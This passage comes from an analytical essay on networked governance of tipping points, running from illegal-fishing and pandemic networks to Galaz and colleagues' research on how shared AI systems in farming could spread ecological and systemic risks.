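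Another objection is that these are not all tipping points in the strict sense. This matters little for explaining why people cooperate, because the study deals with perceived tipping points, and a minister who expects a collapse will act on that expectation whether or not it is correct. The objection matters more for judging whether the cooperation worked. The toothfish network stopped a lot of crime and saved many albatrosses, but if the toothfish were never close to a threshold, it did not show that networks can prevent a regime shift.

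The looser definition also groups three different jobs. The toothfish network tried to prevent a collapse that scientists feared. Epidemic networks mostly respond after a disease has begun to spread, and PaCFA tried to prepare institutions for a slow change. The networks developed similar features despite these differences, which is interesting, but there is only one case of each job.

If networks form in response to a sense of urgency, they may not form around dangers that nobody finds urgent. The Indian groundwater that feeds East Africa's rain could be an example. A false alarm could also draw money and attention away from a problem that needed them more.

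Perhaps the most serious objection is that the study covers only networks that formed and lasted. Suppose ten groups of organisations each set up a central secretariat and recruit a varied membership, and seven soon fall apart. Someone who examines only the three survivors may conclude that these features kept them together, although the other seven had them too. Österblom and Bodin's survey has a similar limit, because it covered only organisations that were taking part in the effort against illegal fishing. The conclusions are rightly described as tentative, but that doesn't remove the bias. A better test would also include networks that broke up and fisheries that were threatened but where no network formed.

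The toothfish network also had unusual advantages. The fish is valuable, and a large share of it goes to a few rich markets. Licensed companies lose money to illegal boats, so they have reason to report them. Several wealthy states patrol the fishing grounds. Österblom and Bodin write that such cooperation needs trust, continuous funding and incentives to take part, and that developing countries are particularly vulnerable to illegal fishing because their capacity to govern is limited. They cite estimates that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing takes 11 to 26 million tonnes a year worldwide. Even at its peak, the illegal toothfish catch was no more than about 0.3 per cent of that.

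### Covid-19 and the epidemic network

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test of the epidemic network. WHO picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, alerted its outbreak network within days, and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up at the request of its member states, published its evaluation, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic*. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

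Those eight days mattered, but the panel found a longer delay afterwards. Many governments waited to see what would happen, and the world lost most of February, when it might still have contained the virus. WHO could advise governments but could not make them act. It also could not freely publish what it knew about an outbreak, or send investigators without the consent of the country concerned. The panel recommended giving it both powers.

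The pandemic therefore supported the proposition about information more than the one about rapid responses at several levels. News of the outbreak spread quickly, at least once it had left Wuhan, but national governments decided whether to spend money or close borders. In the 2014 framework, a sense of urgency brings a network together, but in early 2020 the network already existed and the governments it depended on lacked urgency. The panel judged the whole international system, however, so its report can't show how well the outbreak network itself performed.

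Dearing and colleagues report that the steering committee adopted the network's first formal strategy, for 2022 to 2026, after a global meeting of partners in 2021. One aim is to work more closely with affected communities. Having a strategy and 300 partners makes the network more formal and more diverse, in line with the propositions' recommendations, but gives it no authority over a hesitant government.

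### Which kinds of governance cope with surprises

Galaz had been cautious about networks well before the pandemic. In *Governance and Complexity* (2008), he and the political scientist Andreas Duit asked how different types of governance would handle thresholds, surprises and cascades. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Governance and complexity* (2009), a summary of their article, notes that hierarchical government was giving way to partnerships, voluntary schemes and self-government just as environmental change was speeding up. Duit and Galaz thought the difficulties of steering such arrangements were hard to foresee. Policy-making also goes through long quiet periods and sudden changes. In a passage quoted in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, they point out that many of the systems people try to govern behave in similarly complex ways.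 A law may therefore be slow to change when the lake it governs is changing quickly.

Their typology depends on two abilities. Exploitation is the ability to make good use of what already works, such as laws, budgets and routines. Exploration is the ability to learn and try out alternatives. Together they give four types:

| | Little exploration | Much exploration |
|---|---|---|
| **Much exploitation** | Rigid | Robust |
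| **Little exploitation** | Fragile | Flexible |

A rigid water authority runs its treatment plant cheaply and well for decades but doesn't know what to do when toxic algae appear. A flexible one may quickly find a solution but lack the staff and legal powers to put it into practice. A robust authority can find a solution and carry it out, but it has to pay for experiments in years when nothing goes wrong, which is when a finance ministry is most likely to cut them. By this measure, CCAMLR looks fairly robust, while PaCFA was closer to flexible.

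Duit and Galaz also examined how the types combine across levels, where one level can buffer or weaken another. A robust national agency might rescue a fragile town, while a rigid one might forbid the town to try something new. The article presents these effects as hypotheses and does not measure them. A real government may well be rigid about water and flexible about disease at the same time.

Galaz wrote about related topics in a 2014 report, *Connected Risks, Connected Solutions?* In 2017, he and colleagues, including the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and the crisis researcher Arjen Boin, reviewed what several social sciences had learned about governing globally networked risks. They thought it was still unclear whether networked environmental risks could be governed at all, and they drew five insights from the research.

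The first two insights are that international institutions influence what states do, and that international norms and legal mechanisms have effects of their own. Models of contagion tend to leave these out, but the toothfish documents changed how captains and importers behaved thousands of kilometres from any patrol ship. The third is that institutions must be able to cope with crises that cross both borders and sectors, which is hard when each institution covers only one subject. The fourth is that innovation can be a strategy against risks that nobody can predict, much like exploration in the earlier article. The last concerns legitimacy. A body that orders a country to close its ports or cull its poultry needs that country to accept its right to do so, especially if the benefits go mainly to others.

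### Proposals for governing cascades

Much of this work is now called "cascade governance". The 2023 Global Tipping Points report cites Galaz's 2017 review and defines the aim as keeping the risk of cascades low by managing the links between systems. Governments could separate some systems from one another, slow the flows between them, or make supply chains traceable. In finance, for example, regulators could make each bank hold more capital so that it can absorb a larger loss before passing it on. If banks differ from one another, the same shock is also less likely to ruin them all. The report also recommends crisis plans, regular assessments of systemic risk, and back-up systems for infrastructure and supply chains.

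Slowing the spread of something harmful often requires information to move faster. The toothfish scheme slowed the trade in illegal fish by speeding up the exchange of documents and reports of sightings, and a quarantine works only if news of an infection travels faster than the infection itself. A government that loosened its international connections indiscriminately could reduce its exposure to such dangers but also lose the warnings about them.

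By 2025 the discussion had become more urgent and the politics more difficult. In its report that year, Global Tipping Points warned that the world would soon pass 1.5 degrees of warming and that international cooperation was weakening. It recommended precaution, anticipation and governance of systemic risk, through a flexible agenda that could advance at several levels even in bad political conditions.

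One proposal would create monitoring and response facilities, each devoted to one part of the climate system that could tip. Global Tipping Points' *TERMF Concept Note* (2025) describes closely knit groups joined in a looser network. The groups would first learn from one another and later share standards and information. According to Brookings' *Governing Earth system tipping points*, the facilities would have regional leadership and would first try to remove whatever keeps regional signs of change from leading to action. Brookings also describes the idea of a UN Climate Change Council to speed up the Paris Agreement.

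The design resembles the networks that Galaz and his co-authors studied, and has a similar weakness in the ties between its parts. A facility for the Greenland ice sheet and another for the Atlantic's overturning circulation might each do excellent work, but a cascade would run between the two systems, and the ties between facilities are the loosest in the plan and are expected to develop last. Meng and Chen want researchers to study the connections between such systems. They propose using percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network suddenly joins up or falls apart as its links change, and models with several layers, in which a disturbance can pass from one kind of system to another. Such models could help planners decide which facilities need close ties from the start.

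Better forecasts would not be enough, as the delayed response to COVID-19 in February 2020 showed. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* describes the same problem with climate tipping points, for which nobody has agreed what level of danger should trigger action, who may authorise it or what they should do. It recommends rehearsals and responses that governments approve in advance, with the famine warning system FEWS NET as a model. These measures would directly address the kind of delay that the pandemic panel criticised. But famine forecasters can use many past droughts and harvests to decide when to raise an alarm. No one has observed a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so governments would have to agree in advance to act on a much less certain signal and accept some false alarms.

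## How the framework was carried over to artificial intelligence

A farmer who installs automated irrigation becomes connected to the company that runs the software, the data centre that stores the farm's records, and every other farm that uses the same program. Galaz wanted to know whether shocks could spread through these connections, as they do through trade or shared water. After two workshops in 2019, he studied the question with Centeno's group at Princeton and researchers from several other institutions. Their article, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), deals mainly with farming, forestry and fishing.

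The discussion-paper version of *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) takes its main concept, systemic risk, directly from earlier work, citing Centeno and Helbing for the definition. It adds machine intelligence to the interactions between people and their environment. For example, farmers and a lake already affect each other, and now a program that learns from the farmers' data also influences what they do.

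The authors used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. They included the equipment it steers, such as smart tractors. They focused on the growing connections between people, machines and ecosystems rather than on AI's energy use and carbon footprint, which others had already studied. A small error in a connected system may cause disproportionately large damage, whereas the harm from a data centre's electricity use grows roughly in line with the amount it uses.

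### From software to ecosystems

Connected equipment can pass on a failure even if people manage every part properly. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures "normal accidents" because they come from the ordinary workings of a complex system. Galaz and colleagues think a fault in a regional network of connected farms could spread through the food supply chain in this way. An attacker could also cause the fault. A "virtual farm", a computer model fed by a real farm's sensors, usually needs more computing power than the farm has, so the data travel to a remote server and back. The attacker could interfere with the sensors, the wireless link, the server or the signal that opens a valve.

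In June 2021, attackers shut down numerous American meat plants with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI and the US Department of Agriculture had also raised concerns about cyberattacks on farming, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, a summary of the article by co-author Seth Baum. The attack and the warnings show that food production is vulnerable to hackers, but they are not evidence of an ecological cascade. The article does not report that any ecosystem changed or that AI played a part. To cause an ecological crisis, an attacker might have to disable a farm's waste controls long enough to push a lake past its threshold.

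AI could also weaken an ecosystem while working as its designers intended. A program that raises the yield of one crop pays best on large farms, which can spread the fixed cost over more land and save more on labour. Owners then have a reason to enlarge their farms and grow fewer kinds of crops. The simpler landscape supports fewer of the species that pollinate plants and control pests. Yields may stay high until a drought or a new pest arrives, and by then the landscape has lost much of its resilience. Nyström and colleagues had made the same argument about global food production in general.

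Ecologists have good evidence that a loss of diversity makes farmland more vulnerable. The claim that AI makes landscapes simpler has weaker support. Galaz and his co-authors acknowledge that it will be difficult to test, because land use changes for many reasons unrelated to technology. AI could even benefit ecosystems, since a program that puts fertiliser only where the crop needs it would reduce the nutrients reaching a lake. But the article cites research in which many farmers misused precision equipment and applied more nitrogen, hoping for higher yields.

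Efficiency can also backfire when cheaper production leads people to produce more, which economists call a rebound effect. In *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for AI research to take the whole planet into account, the computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz cites a study in which self-driving technology cut cars' operating emissions by 21 per cent on average. Over the full life cycle, including manufacturing and extra driving, self-driving electric cars might still emit about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones. Farmers may respond differently from motorists, but the example shows why a saving on each field does not guarantee a saving overall.

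Another danger is that people use a model where it doesn't fit. A model trained on large, data-rich industrial farms may give the wrong advice to a smallholder who grows different crops on different soil. The discussion paper mentions forest and carbon models that were developed in Australia and caused controversy in Indonesia, possibly in part for this reason. An ecosystem can also change until a model no longer fits it. Twenty years of data from a clear lake don't show how that lake behaves when it is turbid, so a model trained on them could be least reliable just after a regime shift, when people most need its advice.

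Unequal access is also one of the four risks in the published article. Smallholders often lack the data and mobile technology that these systems require, so most of the gains may go to larger farms. Suppliers could also use what they learn about customers to charge some of them more or lock them into bad contracts. The article raises similar concerns about small-scale fisheries and coastal communities, which employ about 37 million people, and small forestry businesses, which employ another 41 million. Unequal access is mainly a question of fairness and contributes to a cascade only indirectly, for instance if small, varied farms go out of business or poor households have nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

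The discussion paper had a fifth risk, misinformation, which does not appear in the published abstract. False claims can spread during an emergency and undermine the response, as the paper illustrates with conspiracy theories about the American wildfires of September 2020. It also mentions early reports of automated accounts spreading such theories during the Australian bushfires of 2019, but advises treating these reports with care. The risk fits Galaz's earlier work, because if networks form when people perceive a tipping point, a false story could create needless urgency or stop people from seeing a real danger as urgent.

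### One adviser for a hundred farms

A hypothetical example shows how bad advice could cause an ecological loss. A hundred farms surround a lake, and all of them buy fertiliser advice from the same company. The company trained its model on farms with clay soil, which holds phosphorus well. The soil around the lake is sandy, so more phosphorus washes out and the recommended dose is too high. The crops look healthy and nobody complains. The surplus phosphorus collects in the lake's mud for years while the water stays clear. Then a summer storm tears up the plant beds, algae take over and the waterworks close. The company corrects its model the next day, but the lake stays turbid because of hysteresis.

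Farmers also make mistakes without software, but many of these cancel out when the farmers make them separately. Suppose that a farmer working alone typically misses the right dose by 20 kilograms per hectare in either direction, and that the lake tips if the farms apply an average of 10 kilograms per hectare too much. If the errors are independent, the average over a hundred farms typically misses by only 20 ÷ √100 = 2 kilograms per hectare. With one shared adviser, every farm makes the same error, so the errors don't cancel out. The table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

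| Source of advice | Typical error on each farm | Typical error in the average | Chance that the lake tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred separate judgements | 20 kg | 2 kg | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| One system, equally accurate | 20 kg | 20 kg | About 31% |
| One system, five times as accurate | 4 kg | 4 kg | About 0.6% |

The most accurate system is better for every farmer but far more dangerous for the lake than a hundred separate judgements. The real difference in risk would be smaller, because neighbouring farmers buy from the same dealers and respond to the same prices, so their errors are not independent. A single system is also easier to correct than a hundred farmers, if someone notices the mistake in time. Each step in the example is plausible, but Galaz and his co-authors do not report a case where the whole sequence happened.

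### What the 2021 data can show

The authors did collect data, on where the technology was spreading and on whether anyone was paying attention to its environmental risks. They found the companies through Crunchbase, a commercial database of technology firms and investors. The two versions of the paper give different figures:

| | Discussion paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 339 | 1,114 |
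| Companies with funding data | 177 | Not given in the main text |
| Share of companies with public data policies | 14% | Not given in the main text |
| AI-ethics documents | 186 | 186 |

Both versions date from 2021, so the threefold difference in the number of companies probably reflects a change in how the authors selected them rather than rapid growth. According to Baum's summary, investment totaled $8.5 billion between 2007 and 2020, mostly in agriculture. The United States had the most companies, but China had invested almost three and a half times as much.

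These figures are reasonable evidence of growing commercial interest. But the count includes companies that make sensors and robots as well as those that analyse data with AI, and it does not show how many farms use each product. A researcher would need to know how many farms depend on the same model to judge the danger in the example of the hundred farms. The 14 per cent figure, about 47 of the 339 companies, shows that few companies publish their data policies, but a company without a public policy may still handle data carefully.

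The authors counted keywords in the 186 documents, which set out principles for responsible or ethical AI. Terms about transparency, bias and accountability appeared far more often than terms about the climate or the environment. The authors call this a rough and imperfect measure, but other researchers have since reached similar results. Pérez-Ortiz cites analyses in which only 16 to 26 per cent of AI-ethics guidelines explicitly addressed non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecosystems.

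The European Union's proposed AI Act had the same gap: as it stood in 2021, it treated environmental sustainability as voluntary. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create new sustainability risks* (2021), Galaz said that anyone serious about using AI for sustainability urgently needed to close this gap. He and his co-authors proposed a mix of voluntary and compulsory rules that governments and companies could adapt as ecosystems and technology changed. This resembles the diverse, flexible networks he had recommended for fisheries and epidemics.

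The data therefore show uptake and neglect, but not a cascade. The authors describe many of the risks as tentative and difficult to quantify. They also could not tell how much of the risk came from AI itself and how much came from people using a new technology in unfamiliar settings before the rules had adapted.

### *Dark Machines* and AI as a research tool

Galaz's tone was sharper in his 2025 book, *Dark Machines*. According to the Beijer Institute, he argues that it is naive and dangerous to assume digital technology will help people deal with environmental change. According to the book, AI may instead worsen discrimination and inequality, spread misinformation and amplify risks to people and the planet. Galaz told the institute that discussions of AI and sustainability had lacked "a proper systems view" and had ignored power and politics.

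The book also covers the energy, water and hardware that AI consumes, which the 2021 article had set aside. It returns to misinformation, this time the convincing fake images, video and sound that generative AI can produce. Galaz accepts that technical improvements could reduce the harm, but wants legal and economic measures to replace self-regulation. The case for making companies measure and cut their footprint does not depend on cascades, since electricity and water use do damage even if their effects don't spread.

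Later that year, Galaz and Maria Schewenius edited a much more hopeful report, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025). It treats AI mainly as a set of research methods, and its summary calls the technology "an opportunity the world cannot afford to miss". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design. Two of the co-authors, Drew Purves and Claudia van der Salm, work there, and van der Salm helped with the summary, conclusions and recommendations. Galaz also receives support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The report discloses all of this. The funding is a good reason to check the report's optimistic claims, but it does not show that Google shaped them.

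One chapter, by Louis Delannoy, Magnus Nyström and Juan Rocha, considers how AI could help researchers study interconnected shocks. It emphasises the rise in co-occurring shocks before 2000 but does not mention the later decline. In one of its examples, a team used a language model to help extract records of more than 22,000 disasters from Wikipedia, but the result was no better than existing databases. In another, a system called VIEWS can forecast political violence up to three years ahead. But most models still predict one type of hazard at a time, and a model that predicts averages well can be poor at predicting the extremes that cause disasters.

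According to another chapter, machine learning could detect cascading interactions in observations of the Earth, for example between the Atlantic's overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. AI can also imitate slow climate models using much less computing power. One such program simulates the atmosphere almost a hundred times faster than the model it imitates, so scientists can test many more possibilities. If these methods work well, AI could provide some of the warnings that policymakers now lack. However, there is little past data on climate tipping to train AI on, and a program that imitates a climate model repeats any mistakes in that model.

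The report's chapter on risks, which Galaz co-wrote with Schewenius and Samuel Segun, has sections on AI's material footprint, on bias and false output, and on gaps in data, but none devoted to cascading failure. The report's summary likewise lists footprint, bias and unequal access as the risks that need careful handling. This does not mean that Galaz had abandoned the idea of cascading risks. He and his co-authors say the chapter's list is not exhaustive, and they were writing for scientists who want to use AI in their research, not for companies that use it to run farms.

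Its evidence on unequal access is stronger than in 2021. A review of more than 8,500 studies of AI in sustainability science counted how often each country appeared in the research or in the first two authors' affiliations. The United States appeared 2,548 times and China 2,286 times. Niger, whose population may double by 2054, and Tuvalu, which is highly vulnerable to sea-level rise, did not appear. A model that draws on this research may therefore be least reliable in some of the places that most need a warning.

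### The German assessment

The most detailed extension of the 2021 article came from the German Informatics Society, which carried out an assessment with funding from Germany's research ministry. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), its authors divide the problem into three levels:

- Structural conditions are the circumstances in which companies develop AI, such as concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy.
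- Risk amplification mechanisms are the ways in which harm grows or spreads, including rebound effects, dependence on one technology, biased models and links between essential services.
- Manifested impacts are the results, from polluted water and lost local knowledge to cascading failures.

The impacts can reinforce the conditions that produced them. For example, farmers who rely on an advisory program may gradually lose their knowledge of local soils and come to depend more on the program's owner, who gains power and data. The framework therefore has a feedback like the one that keeps a lake turbid, which was not clearly present in the four separate risks of 2021.

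For their agriculture case study, Schön and colleagues interviewed specialists in biodiversity data and in food and water security. The biodiversity specialist explained that private firms in Germany collect wildlife data for environmental impact assessments but usually give them only to the client. Volunteers tend to record birds along roads and paths, so a modeller who overlooks this might wrongly conclude that birds prefer those places. The food specialist feared that AI would encourage overproduction and make farmers forget traditional methods. An attacker could also subtly alter a model to give bad advice, deliberately causing the kind of error described in the hypothetical lake example.

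The assessment rests on a literature review and six interviews, two for each of its three case studies. It states that the interviews illustrate its framework and are not evidence of how common the problems are. It also acknowledges that the evidence for large-scale disruption of ecosystems has not been quantified. Its conclusion that AI is on course to accelerate environmental harm is therefore stronger than its evidence on cascades supports.

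The assessment does not independently confirm the 2021 article either, because it repeatedly cites that article for its own claims about cascading failure. Pérez-Ortiz cites both works. She credits Galaz and his co-authors with the point that local failures can cascade when many systems rely on the same models and data, but Schön and colleagues make that point much more directly. As later writers repeat an argument, it can come to look well established even though its first authors called it tentative.

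The assessment's most concrete evidence comes from waste sorting. A robotics researcher reported that a model trained at one American recycling plant did not work at another nearby. The machine-learning lead at a waste robotics company described a similar problem. The company had tried to build one universal model, found it very costly, and now makes new models for individual sites, sometimes with one person working for a week. Models can fail when moved to a new site, but companies can adapt them to each place, which would also make it less likely that all their customers suffer the same error. A company that sells fertiliser advice may be slower to do this, because surplus phosphorus can lie in a lake for years before anyone notices, whereas buyers of recycled material send back a badly sorted load.
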